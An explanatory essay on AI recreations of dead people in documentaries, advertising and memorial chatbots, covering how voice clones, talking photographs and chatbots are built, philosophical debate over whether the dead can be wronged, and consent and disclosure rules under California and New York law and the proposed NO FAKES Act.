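# Consent and Disclosure for AI Recreations of Dead People in Documentaries, Advertising and Memorial Chatbots

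## What is an AI recreation of a dead person, and what questions does it raise?

An AI recreation of a dead person is new sound, images or conversation made with artificial intelligence to pass for, or stand in for, a particular person who has died. Examples include a cloned voice reading a letter that the person wrote but never read aloud, a new film role for an actor who died before the shoot, a grandmother's photograph that blinks and talks, and a chatbot that replies in the manner of a dead friend. American statutes use a narrower term, "digital replica", for a highly realistic computer-made voice or likeness of an identifiable person. A recreation in the wider sense can stand in for someone without deceiving anyone, as when a widow types to a chatbot of her husband knowing that he is dead.

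An ordinary film biography falls outside the definition because a living actor plays the part. StoryFile, a Californian service, is a borderline case. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes how relatives can ask questions and get answers from video interviews that the person recorded while alive. Software chooses the clip to match each question, but the face, voice and words are genuine.

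The practice has a long history. In 2023, Axios's *AI is resurrecting the dead, with or without permission* recounted that Victorian families photographed relatives after death, and that concert-goers can buy tickets to see holograms of the singers Buddy Holly and Roy Orbison. During the 2010s, studios reanimated Bruce Lee and Michael Jackson and gave Carrie Fisher and Peter Cushing film appearances after their deaths. At first, only film and music companies with large budgets could do such work, according to the University of Liverpool's *Digital necromancy*. Generative AI, software that produces new text, sound and pictures from patterns in existing ones, made it available to everyone else. By 2024, Chinese firms would turn a photograph into a moving, speaking likeness for as little as 20 yuan (about three dollars), Spitale and Germani report.

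### How makers build a recreation

A voice clone is a synthetic voice, built from recordings of one person, that can speak any text, including things the person never said. Developers first train a general model on a very large amount of recorded speech to turn text into natural speech, then adapt it to one speaker. *Voice cloning*, an explanation by ElevenLabs, which sells the service, describes two methods. In the instant method, the model uses a short recording as a reference each time it generates speech, without being retrained. Less than two minutes of audio can be enough, but a clone based on calm narration may be unreliable when the script calls for strong emotion. In the professional method, the company retrains the model on about 30 minutes of clean recordings, which makes the voice more consistent across moods. Both methods capture the speaker's timbre, cadence, accent and pronunciation.

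A voice clone of a dead person has to be made from surviving recordings, and the amount of recording needed has fallen quickly. The developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese AI models, reported in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) that three seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, and they released their models under an open licence. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, described another free model that speaks in real time on a phone or a light laptop. It represents a speaker as a list of 192 numbers and generates speech from that list and the text. On an automatic measure of how alike two voices are, its clones scored 81.2 out of 100 against the sample, while genuine second recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8. These scores do not predict how alike the voices would sound to a widow.

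ElevenLabs asks users to pass a voice check before it clones a voice. The company says the check confirms that the person making the request is present and taking part, but cannot guarantee that the uploaded recording is theirs. Nobody can pass such a check on a dead person's behalf, and someone who runs a free model at home doesn't face one.

A talking video of a person can be made from a single photograph. In *CatPortrait*, Ni, Fang and colleagues (2026) fit a three-dimensional model of a face to the portrait, producing a mask with the right shape but no skin. The mask's movement can come from a video of another person or from recorded speech, which a second program uses to predict how the mouth, expression and head would move. The software places the moving mask beside the portrait in one double-width frame, and a general video generator fills in the portrait half to match. The mask is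 then cropped off, leaving the talking photograph.

The recreation therefore has the dead person's face, but its movements come from someone else, or from an average of the strangers in the training videos. HeyGen, a company that sells talking avatars, argues in *Avatar V* (2026) that one photograph shows only one angle, one light and one expression, so software has to invent the rest. Its own system works from a video lasting between a few seconds and several minutes, and also copies the person's talking rhythm, habitual expressions and gestures. It clones the voice from as little as ten seconds. HeyGen has a product to sell, but its point about photographs holds, because a still picture contains no information about how somebody laughed.

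Replacing a face starts from a living actor's performance. The software puts in the dead person's face while keeping the actor's expression, pose and gaze, along with the lighting and background. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, noticed that standard training hardly penalises a system for leaving the wrong person in place, because so little of the picture changes when only the identity does. They added a face-recognition program to the training to score how closely each result resembles the intended person. They also had the system regenerate only the area around the face, which greatly reduces computation. From one source image, their system produces 20 frames a second on a single high-end home graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes.

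A memorial chatbot is an AI program that imitates a dead person, usually based on messages, recordings or relatives' descriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, a software entrepreneur, made an early one in 2016 from the text messages of her late friend Roman Mazurenko. Developers now start with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can hold a conversation, and adapt it to one person through retrieval, retraining or both. Retrieval adds relevant old messages to the model's input before each reply, without changing the model. Retraining adjusts the model until its writing resembles those messages.

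*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built to imitate its first-named author, a living man of 29. He gathered 434,085 of his messages from six platforms, took a 120-question personality test, described his writing style and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography in an hour. Before each reply, the software searched the messages for the 50 passages closest to the current chat and gave them to the model with the other three documents. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden partners and tried to pick out the real man. The judges chose the program in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend pretending to be him, and chose the man himself in 13 of 20 rounds against the program. Guessing would often produce similar results, so the trial does not show whether the program can pass for its subject. Friends did little better when every player was human, finding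 the real person in 17 of 30 rounds. The rules also steered players towards set topics, such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper, and barred questions about shared memories, which a bereaved spouse would probably ask about.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result in *Individual Turing Test*, using ten years of a volunteer's messages. Judges ranked the volunteer's real replies among several machine imitations. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred the best imitation to the real replies, but seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first. Retraining reproduced the volunteer's style, retrieval reproduced their opinions, and systems that combined the two did best. The study was small, and its model was modest even at the time. The Google model that Wellyanto and colleagues used is also out of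 date. Current models may well do better with the same archives, and neither study looked for the smallest archive that would work.

Both experiments had a living subject, who could take a personality test or write an autobiography. A family that builds a memorial chatbot after a death has to supply those parts from its own memory, unless the data donor, the person whose data goes into the chatbot, prepared them in advance. The archive also contains other people's messages. The subject of *Who are you?* had written only 38.9% of the messages in his archive, and 2,949 other people had written the rest.

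### Settings and parties

Documentary film-makers can use a recreation to have a subject speak lines they were never recorded saying, even though viewers expect a documentary to record what happened. Audiences of fiction know that the story is invented but may not know that the performer is dead. An advertisement goes further and has the dead person endorse a product. People who commission a recreation for private mourning are usually its audience as well. Joshua Barbeau, for instance, used a website called Project December to chat with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death.

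A recreation made for private use can later be shown to the public, even when the same family still controls it. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, made an AI version of him and at first used it privately to hear his voice. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in public as part of the parents' campaign for gun control.

The dead person has the most obvious stake, though philosophers dispute whether the dead have interests. Relatives have their own grief and memories to protect, and do not always welcome a tribute. When fans made an avatar of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents objected that the video "exposed scars" and that nobody had asked them. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, called AI versions of her father "personally disturbing".

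The rights holder is the heir, estate or company that owns whatever legal right exists to control a dead person's name, voice and likeness. It may be a grieving daughter or a firm that bought the rights and had no personal connection to the dead person. The makers include the director, advertiser or app company, and their software suppliers. Audiences include cinema-goers and chatbot users, and some people encounter a recreation without choosing to. Spitale and Germani give the example of a domestic abuse survivor who comes across an AI version of the abuser.

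### Consent and disclosure

In every setting, an AI recreation of a dead person raises the questions of who consented to it and who told viewers or users that it was made with AI. Consent may be advance consent, which the person gave while alive, or proxy consent, which relatives, an executor or a rights holder gave after the death. Disclosure may be a label, a spoken notice, a credit or something else. Spitale and Germani list consent and clear disclosure as separate requirements for an acceptable recreation, and the invented cases below show how a maker can meet one and fail the other.

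| | The maker told the audience | The maker did not tell the audience |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone entitled to agree did so** | A novelist licenses her voice for audiobooks before she dies. Each recording opens with a notice that the voice is synthetic. | A widower lets a director clone his late wife's voice to read her letters. The film carries no notice, and viewers think they are hearing an old tape. |
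| **Nobody entitled to agree did so** | A fan posts a dead singer performing a new song, with "made with AI" across the picture. The singer's children learn of it from the news. | A tea company puts a dead actor in a commercial without asking his heirs. Viewers suppose that he filmed it years ago. |

Consent and disclosure protect different people, as the cases of the director and the fan show. The widower can perhaps consent on his wife's behalf, but he cannot waive the viewers' interest in knowing what they are hearing. The fan's label informs viewers but does nothing to protect the children. A label would not have satisfied Qiao's parents either, because they did not complain that anyone had mistaken the avatar for their son.

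Consent and disclosure still affect each other. A person may agree to a recreation only if the audience is told about it, so leaving out the label would also violate their consent. Both also come in degrees, which the four boxes do not show. The novelist agreed to audiobooks, and her permission does not obviously cover a political advertisement. One child may agree to a recreation while another refuses. A notice at the end of the closing credits informs only the viewers who are still watching.

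### A survey of cases

The widest collection of real examples is in *Artificially alive*, by the media scholars Divon and Pentzold (2025), who analysed 50 cases from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia. In a later essay for general readers, allAfrica's *AI Can Make the Dead Talk*, they wrote that they had collected more than 70 cases and compared them for similarities of purpose and use. They also noted which data and AI tools went into each case and which people or institutions were behind it. They identified three types from the comparison.

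They call the first spectacularisation, the restaging of famous people as entertainment. In examples of this type, Whitney Houston performs other singers' songs and Elizabeth II raps. Sociopoliticisation brings back victims of violence to testify, commemorate or warn. In one set of videos, a woman who was raped and murdered in Tanzania tells others not to travel alone. Mundanisation is the everyday revival of parents, partners and children through chatbots or synthetic media. Steigman (2026), in *Artificially Alive*, a press notice on the study, calls this type the fastest-growing. The study cannot establish that, or what share of recreations is made without permission, because the researchers gathered examples for comparison and did not sample them in a way that would yield rates.

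Divon and Pentzold's main idea is "spectral labor", by which they mean that the dead become involuntary sources of data, likeness and feeling for others to circulate and sell. The term fits Houston's new repertoire and the Tanzanian videos well. It fits HereAfter AI less well, because that service builds an audio chat from stories a person chose to record. Whether the term fits therefore depends on consent, and Divon and Pentzold's leading question is who authorises these afterlives.

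They say less about disclosure, though their examples differ sharply in how easily they could mislead viewers. Nobody will mistake a rapping queen for archive footage, but a viewer who has never heard of the Tanzanian case could easily take the woman in the video for a living survivor.

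## Can the dead be wronged, and who may agree for them?

Divon and Pentzold's phrase "spectral labor" implies that a maker can do something to dead people against their will. For more than two thousand years, philosophers have disagreed about whether this is possible. If the dead can be wronged, their own wishes count even when every surviving relative is content. Otherwise, a film-maker or app company needs permission only for the sake of the living.

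### Whether anything can harm a dead person

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, told a follower that death is nothing to us, because "good and evil imply awareness" and death ends awareness. He was writing about the fear of death, but his reasoning applies equally to what other people do afterwards:

1. Something is good or bad for a person only if it affects what the person experiences.
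2. A dead person experiences nothing.
3. So nothing that happens after a death is good or bad for the person who died.

Suppose an actress refused all her life to appear in advertisements, and after her death a perfume company clones her voice for one. On this reasoning the company has done nothing bad to her, whatever her family feels.

Philosophers who resist the conclusion usually attack step 1. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) considered a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back, and who never finds out. Step 1 implies that the man has suffered no misfortune. Nagel thought he had, because discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy only if betrayal is already bad. He thought a dead man also suffers a misfortune when an executor ignores his will, and he called the breaking of a deathbed promise "an injury to the dead man".

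The betrayed man in Nagel's example is still alive, however, and Epicurus also argued that a person and that person's death never exist together. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025), a survey of the debate, states the underlying principle that something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists at that time. The words "in itself" allow for cases like a company dumping toxic waste two years before a child's birth. The dumping can harm the child, but the illness comes when the child exists. The actress will never exist again, so one can agree with Nagel about the betrayed man and still hold that the perfume company cannot harm her.

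Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, tried to explain who is harmed when a dead person is wronged. *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) analysed harm as the invasion of a person's interests and proposed that the interests themselves, which can outlast the person, are harmed. By 1984 Feinberg had given this up because, he said, it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right". He moved to the view George Pitcher defended that year, that the victim is the person who held the interest while alive.

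According to Hauskeller (2017), Pitcher counted an event as harmful when it goes against one of a person's more important desires and interests. While she was alive, the actress wanted never to sell perfume. The company's later advertisement makes it true that, even then, her wish was going to fail. The harm therefore falls in the years when she held the wish and was alive to be harmed.

Heathwood argues that this does not require the advertisement to change the past, and compares it with a smoker, Mia, who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes another in five years, she makes it true that today's was not her last, but nothing travels back in time. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor accepts examples of this sort but asks why harm should work the same way. Heathwood answers that this takes only one more assumption, that anyone whose wish will fail is worse off for that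 while they hold it.

The critics' best objections concern that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), David Velleman holds that a person's present well-being cannot depend on what happens later. Ernest Partridge, whom *The interests of the dead* quotes as writing "Nothing happens to the dead," argued that a failed desire harms only someone who still has it. Richard Brandt's example makes this plausible. Brandt's six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster when he turns fifty. If he no longer cares by then, missing the ride does him no harm. The dead no longer care about anything, so by the same reasoning their failed desires do not harm them.

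Derek Parfit replied that only some desires are conditional on the person still having them. The boy presumably wants the ride only if he still wants it at fifty. Nobody wants a cremation on condition that they still want it once they are dead, and the actress meant her refusal to hold when she could no longer repeat it. Heathwood thinks this reply is incomplete. A stubborn child might insist on the ride even if he later loses interest, and his family would still be right to ignore that wish forty-four years later. It also doesn't help to say that the boy changed his mind while the dead did not, since the family could ignore the wish even if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

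Heathwood leaves the question open. But the roller coaster story seems a poor guide to the dead, because in every version the man of fifty has present wishes that can take priority over those he had as a boy, while the actress has no later self with different wishes.

If Pitcher is right, the same kind of recreation can harm one person and benefit another, depending on what each wanted. The actor Paul Walker died after filming half of *Fast and Furious 7*, and the makers recreated him digitally to complete it, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2015). If Walker badly wanted the film finished, the recreation benefited him. On his view, though, a recreation can't harm someone who never formed a relevant wish, even a general one about privacy or reputation. Barbara Levenbook would protect that person too. She holds that degradation is bad for people whatever they want, and that someone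 who sexually abuses a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is. A pornographic recreation would presumably degrade the person as well. Her critics reply that nothing can be bad for someone if it has no connection with anything they would care about.

Partridge thought that people can wrong the dead without harming them. Breaking a promise to someone, or violating their rights, may be wrong even if it leaves them no worse off. But Epicurus's second point is also a problem for this view, since a person who does not exist may be no more able to hold a right than to suffer an injury. Taylor denies that the dead can be either harmed or wronged.

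### Reasons that do not depend on harm to the dead

Öhman and Floridi, in *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), avoid the dispute by starting from what dead people leave behind. They regard a person's messages, photographs and profiles as an "informational corpse", part of who the person was and not merely property. They look to museums for rules, since museums also display remains that are hard to assign to an owner. The 1986 code of the International Council of Museums (ICOM) called for staff to handle human remains in keeping with human dignity, a standard Öhman and Floridi value because it applies whether or not the dead are aware of anything. Applied to data, it would forbid a company to use a dead person's remains solely for profit, even if the company is their sole legal owner and regardless of what the next of kin want.

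ICOM (2026) has since adopted a new code that gives families a larger role. Under the code, museums should make decisions about human remains together with descendants or the communities of origin, "if known", and should consider restricting use of the remains or returning them where they still matter culturally or spiritually. Staff should also clearly and permanently mark all replicas and digital copies as facsimiles. Museums thus accept duties to consult and disclose that do not depend on showing that the dead can suffer.

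The comparison is weaker where a recreation adds something new. A skull in a museum is part of the dead person's actual body, and displaying it does not attribute new opinions to them, as a recreation can. A permanent mark tells visitors that a plaster cast is not the original, but when a voice clone reads a new script, there is no original performance. The museum codes therefore support a minimum of respect for the data and a rule against passing off copies as genuine, but they offer little guidance on which new performances would be respectful.

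Relatives can be harmed even if Epicurus was right. Qiao Renliang's parents, for example, were alive to be hurt by the fans' avatar. The claim was their own, so they could have waived it. Relatives' claims fade as the people who remember the dead person die, and such claims do not protect someone who leaves no family. On Pitcher's account, the dead person's own claim does not fade, because the victim is the person who lived, whether she died last year or in 1850.

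Viewers have a separate complaint if they mistake a recreation for a recording, because they come to believe something false about what somebody said or did. A notice would prevent this. The deception may also injure the dead person. Nagel's examples include an author whose readers come to believe, after his death, that his brother wrote his books. An audience that believes the actress endorsed the perfume is similarly mistaken about her life.

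### Advance consent and proxy consent

Advance consent answers the objection that Pitcher's account raises, because a maker who follows it fulfils a wish instead of defeating one. But it does so only as far as the person understood what they were agreeing to. Öhman and Floridi point out that companies keep updating their chatbots, so within five years of a user's death the program may be far more sophisticated and more closely tuned to sales than the one the user signed up for. They would bar companies from depicting users in a way radically different from the original chatbot. The dead also cannot complain about the result or withdraw, as a living performer can, so there is good reason to read their permission narrowly. For example, Walker's agreement to act in a film did not obviously cover a digital double.

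When a widow gives proxy consent, she may be waiving her own objection, licensing a right she inherited, or reporting what her husband would have wanted. Only the last bears on any claim of his own. She may know that he hated cameras or turned down interviews, but they may never have discussed voice clones, so she has to infer his answer from how he behaved. Her wish to hear him again may influence her conclusion. Long acquaintance is of limited help, because people can recognise how a man writes, as the volunteer's acquaintances did in Guo and colleagues' experiment, without knowing what he would permit. A director who wants evidence of the husband's wishes should therefore ask what he said or did that bears on them, as well as whether she agrees.

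Öhman and Floridi would not accept a relative's permission for a chatbot. Their minimum rules allow users to upload only data that belongs to them, and exclude making a bot of a dead relative or friend. That would have ruled out Eugenia Kuyda's chatbot of Roman Mazurenko. The rule protects people who never had a chance to refuse, but it also overrides the wishes of those who would have agreed. When a dying man has helped his wife collect the messages, the rule seems too strict.

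Money can make a rights holder's consent weaker evidence of what the dead person would have wanted. Rights holders usually earn nothing by refusing, and taxes can add to the pressure to agree. The New York State Bar Association recounts that after Michael Jackson's death, the US tax authority claimed his estate owed $500 million in taxes and $200 million in penalties. Heirs who face a demand of that size have reason to license whatever will sell. If a company has bought the rights, its staff may never have known the person. Payment also affects the content of a recreation, because a commercially successful chatbot presents the version of the dead person that most appeals to customers, as Öhman and Floridi argue.

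A daughter who takes a fee can still report her father's views truthfully. Her account is more convincing if he left a written record of them, or if a friend who gains nothing says the same. Money can also motivate a refusal, as when heirs turn down a film-maker to protect a rival project they have licensed.

Suppose two of a dead singer's children approve a hologram tour and the third objects. If the singer named someone to decide, that person's answer should stand. Otherwise the children's evidence about her wishes should count for more than their number. One child with a letter in which she mocked hologram concerts has a better case than two who would simply like to see the show. If nobody has evidence, it is safer to side with the child who objects, because the family can approve a tour later but cannot recall videos that have already spread. This would give an estranged child a good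 deal of power, but only over the recreation. A film-maker could still tell the singer's story with archive recordings or an actor.

The case is weaker against a private chatbot that one child builds from the singer's messages to that child. The other children don't have to use it, though it may still draw on things she wrote about them.

When no relative survives, the lack of an objection does not count as permission. Friends, colleagues, a biographer, the person's community or an archive may have evidence of what the person wanted. If a search finds nothing, the maker knows of no specific wish that the recreation would violate, but still owes the remains respect and the audience the truth. In that case, a voice clone reading a speech the person published is easier to defend than one reading their private diary.

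### Robin Williams and Prince

The comedian Robin Williams, who died in August 2014, left unusually clear instructions. According to *Robin Williams’ Publicity Rights* (2015), a Harvard law journal's note on the case, his trust gave the rights to his name, likeness, signature and photographs to the Windfall Foundation, a charity he had created, and restricted the use of his right of publicity for 25 years after his death. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Williams’ kids and wife continue the fight in San Francisco Superior Court* describes the restriction as a ban on all commercial use. After it ends in August 2039, the foundation, not the family, may exploit the rights for the remaining 45 years of protection under Californian law. The law firm Keystone Law says the ban covers a hologram performing stand-up comedy and computer-generated images of Williams in a film.

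Accounts of the terms differ on whether the foundation may already license Williams's image. Kingsley Napley wrote that only the foundation is entitled to exploit it, which could mean that it may already grant licences. Keystone Law, like the Bar Association, understood the ban to cover authorised uses too, and expected no authorised advertisement before 2039. The list of rights leaves out his voice, but the Bar Association treats voice as part of what Californian publicity rights protect, so the restriction probably covers a voice clone in a commercial.

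His motives are less certain. An estate-planning expert quoted in International Business Times' *Why Did Robin Williams Restrict Use Of His Image For 25 Years?* had seen people forbid particular uses, such as Coke commercials, but never a ban of this kind. The expert suggested that it could be about privacy. The New York State Bar Association reports that Williams also wanted to avoid a tax dispute like the one over Jackson's estate, and the gift to charity separated the value of the rights from the rest of his estate. Tax explains the gift better than the ban, because without the ban the foundation could have started raising money from the rights at once. The ban is therefore fair evidence that he did not want early commercial recreations.

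Williams's ban rules out a studio hologram in 2030, and his children cannot lift it because they do not hold the rights. By 2040 the foundation may be free to agree. Its consent would settle the legal question, but it would show only that Williams trusted the foundation to choose, not that he would have liked the show. The ban concerns commercial use, so it offers little guidance on a private chatbot, and it has not stopped app users from making videos of him.

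The musician Prince, who died in 2016, made no provision for his publicity rights in his estate planning, as Keystone Law notes. A studio with the same proposal would have to ask whoever inherited control of those rights. The heirs would then infer his wishes from his interviews, his contracts and the offers he turned down, while standing to profit if they concluded that he would have agreed. If they disagreed with each other, they would have no instruction from him to settle it. A short clause listing the uses he accepted and naming one person to decide about the rest would have spared them most of the guesswork.

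## What consent does American law require?

Whether a company needs consent to recreate a dead person depends on the state, because no federal statute creates a postmortem right of publicity. This right lets heirs or buyers control commercial and some other uses of a dead person's name, voice and likeness. California treats it as property, so Robin Williams could leave his to a charity.

The states differ because their courts and legislatures built the right separately. Judges had long treated the unauthorised commercial use of a person's name or picture as an invasion of privacy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). But a privacy claim normally ends when the person dies, and some people read the California Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* as holding that a celebrity's publicity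 rights expired at death too. California legislators responded in 1984 by making the right inheritable, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the US Supreme Court treated the right of publicity as a financial interest. A human cannonball had sued a broadcaster for showing his entire act on the local news. The Court let his claim stand and compared the right of publicity to patent and copyright, "having little to do with protecting feelings or reputation". American law can therefore protect the right as an asset and require its owner's consent, without deciding whether anyone can harm the dead.

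### Who holds the right in California

Section 3344.1 of California's Civil Code covers people whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died, even if they never used it commercially while alive. A company that uses any of these on goods or in advertising without consent owes the rights holder at least $750 plus its profits from the use, and a court can add punitive damages. The right lasts for 70 years after the death. The text of the law, reproduced online in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), requires the use to take place in California but does not require the dead person to have lived there.

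The right belongs to whoever received it by contract, trust or will. A will that doesn't mention the right still transfers it if it has a clause disposing of "the rest of my estate". Otherwise, half goes to the spouse and half to the children. Parents inherit only if the person left no spouse, children or grandchildren. A brother, a friend or an unmarried partner gets nothing by default, and if nobody qualifies, the right ends. Heirs cannot recover damages for any use that occurs before they register their claim with the state.

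Heirs who together own more than half of the right can decide for all of them. A widow with two children owns exactly half, so she cannot license a recreation alone, but she and one child can do it over the other's objection. The singer's three children in the hologram example would each own a third, so the two who liked the idea could approve the tour. They could do so even if the third had a letter in which their mother mocked hologram concerts, because the law requires only a majority of the shares, whereas the ethical case depended on evidence of what she wanted.

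Most people's identities have no commercial value when they die, so their families have no claim under section 3344.1. The law professor Jennifer Rothman (2024), in *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*, saw no reason to protect only the famous. She also wanted to stop owners from selling the rights to unrelated companies, which she feared would prey on ageing celebrities. She thought estate tax made matters worse because it values the rights as if the heirs would exploit them fully. She suggested letting families choose not to commercialise a dead relative's identity without being taxed on the income they gave up. Legislators adopted none of these proposals when they extended the law to AI recreations later that year.

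### Consent for films and songs

Before that extension, the main gap in California's law was entertainment. The 1984 statute exempted books, plays, films, music and broadcast programmes. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied the exemption to dance lesson videos that included film clips of Fred Astaire, and his widow, Robyn Astaire, joined the Screen Actors Guild in sponsoring a bill to remove it. A 1999 draft would have removed the exemption only for works that used digital technology to alter a dead person's voice or image. The Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade body, objected that this would limit creative expression. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators took the clause out and kept an exemption much like the old one.

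The gap began to matter when software could generate an entire performance. The estate of the comedian George Carlin, who died in 2008, sued a media company in 2024 over an hour-long AI-made comedy special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. The company settled, agreeing to take the special down and to stop using Carlin's voice and likeness without permission, so no court decided whether the exemption protected the special.

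California closed most of the gap in September 2024 with AB 1836, which the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored. Anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a digital replica of a commercially valuable dead person in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording" now needs the rights holder's prior consent. Without it, they owe $10,000 or the rights holder's actual damages, whichever is greater. The definition of a digital replica covers performances the person never gave and genuine ones whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. It excludes authorised remastering, and it also excludes chatbots that only write text, since they reproduce no voice or face.

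Section 3344.1 does not require consent for news, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, for a fleeting appearance, or for an advertisement for such a work. An older clause in the section also exempts political campaigns, so under this section a candidate could use a dead governor's cloned voice without asking the heirs.

A film-maker does not need the heirs' consent to use a replica of a dead person as themselves in a documentary, or in a historical or biographical work. This exemption fails if the film-maker intends to give viewers, and does give them, "the false impression that the work is an authentic recording" of that person. Suppose a director clones a dead novelist's voice to read one of her letters and does not get her heirs' consent. If the film makes clear that the voice is synthetic, the exemption applies. If the director passes the reading off as an old tape and viewers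 believe it, the heirs can claim their $10,000.

The exemption fails only if the director meant to mislead viewers and succeeded, so a director who never thought about what viewers would assume keeps it. The phrase "the work" is also hard to apply to a two-hour film with one minute of cloned speech. The heirs would argue that the director passed off that minute as a real recording, and the director would answer that viewers would not mistake the whole film for one.

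This wording was a compromise. An earlier draft exempted replicas that portrayed people as themselves in any audiovisual work, but every exemption applied only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment". The Motion Picture Association objected that film-makers would have to argue a constitutional case before they could rely on any exemption, and that heirs could sue to suppress unflattering films. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to drop this free-speech condition. The revised exemption covered only documentaries and historical or biographical works.

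Section 3344.1 doesn't directly protect the audience, because only rights holders and, for musicians, their record companies can sue under it. If the late wife in the earlier example had been famous and the widower held the rights, his consent to the voice clone would have satisfied the statute, and viewers who took it for an old tape would have had no claim. Outside documentaries and biographical works, disclosure doesn't replace consent. The fan who posted a dead singer performing a new song would still owe the heirs money even though the video was labeled "made with AI", unless it was parody or commentary.

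When legislators extended the consent rule to films and songs, they also left unamended an old subdivision of the same section that limits liability to uses on goods, in advertising and in selling. A studio could cite that subdivision in its defence, though a court would probably not let it override the new rule.

### New York's abandoned disclaimer

New York's version, section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law, took effect in May 2021, according to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp. It covers people whose permanent home was in New York when they died, so the heirs of a Broadway singer who retired to Florida and died there have no claim under it, even if her cloned voice is used in New York. The right lasts for 40 years and the minimum award is $2,000, according to the current text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*. Heirs must register before they can sue over a use.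 If there was no will, those who own at least 51% of the right can act for the other owners, but they must treat them in good faith and share the proceeds with them.

The original section required consent for a digital replica only if the person had been a performer, meaning someone who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. It covered only the replica's use as a fictional character in a scripted film or programme, or in a live musical performance. These uses were unlawful only if they were likely to deceive the public into thinking that the rights holder had authorised them. A producer could remove that risk by stating conspicuously in the credits, and in any advertisement showing the replica, that nobody had given permission.

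That disclaimer told viewers about consent, but a studio could have met the requirement without mentioning that a computer had made the performance. It also gave the heirs very little, since a producer they had turned down could go ahead anyway and disclose the refusal in the credits.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) on 11 December 2025, and it took effect immediately. The amendment removed both the deception test and the disclaimer. Consent is now required to use a dead performer's replica in any audiovisual work, sound recording or live musical performance, if the user knows that it is a replica and that the rights holder has not authorised it.

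Legislators also rewrote the definition of a digital replica, one of three changes that broadened the law according to *New York State of Mind* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Previously, a replica had to be so realistic that a reasonable observer would take it for a performance by the person depicted. The old definition also excluded recordings made entirely of other sounds "even if such sounds imitate or simulate the voice", an exclusion that the maker of a voice clone could have tried to use as a defence. The new definition closely follows California's. It drops the reasonable observer test and the exclusion for imitated voices, and adds still images and altered versions of real performances.

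The amendment narrowed the definition of a protected performer to someone whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it. The old text required only a performing career and a home in New York, so a session musician unknown to the public may have lost protection. The minimum award did not change. Services that sell or display a replica can now lose their exemption from liability if they do not remove it promptly after receiving a good-faith notice from the rights holder.

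New York's exemption for documentaries, docudramas and biographical works does not require disclosure, so a factually accurate documentary that hides a voice clone from its viewers remains exempt. The exemption used to apply whatever the degree of fictionalisation but now allows "some degree", so a largely invented film may fall outside it. A separate New York law on synthetic performers requires disclosure in some advertisements.

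### The NO FAKES Act

Congress is considering a national right. The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act is in its fourth version since 2023, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the current Senate bill, S. 4591, with 14 colleagues on 20 May 2026. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June. The committee replaced the bill's text with its own version.

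The committee's version of the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would protect every human being, "living or dead", whether or not they had commercial value. It would cover people who died before it passed, and their heirs would hold the right. That would address Rothman's complaint about fame but not the complaint about strangers, since heirs could sell the right to anyone.

Protection would last for ten years after death. A rights holder could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing "active and authorized public use" of the person's voice or likeness in the preceding two years. The bill as introduced did not define such use, so heirs who honoured a person's refusal to be recreated might have had to license some other use to keep the power to refuse. The committee added that a film or recording still on sale is enough. Williams's foundation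 could probably maintain the right by citing his films, without permitting a recreation. Because he died more than ten years ago, it would first have to register within 90 days of the act taking effect.

A schoolteacher whose family has only home videos could not meet that test, so her protection would probably end after ten years, when her children might still be young. Rothman's objection would then apply again in a milder form, because everyone would have the right but in practice mainly the famous could keep it.

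The bill would also limit advance consent. A licence that someone grants while alive could last no more than ten years and would have to describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, unless a union contract covering digital replicas governed it. A novelist who licensed her voice at 60 and died at 75 would leave no licence in force. Her publisher could keep selling the audiobooks it had already made but would need her heirs' written permission for new ones. She could choose who inherited the right, but the bill would not require that person to follow her wishes.

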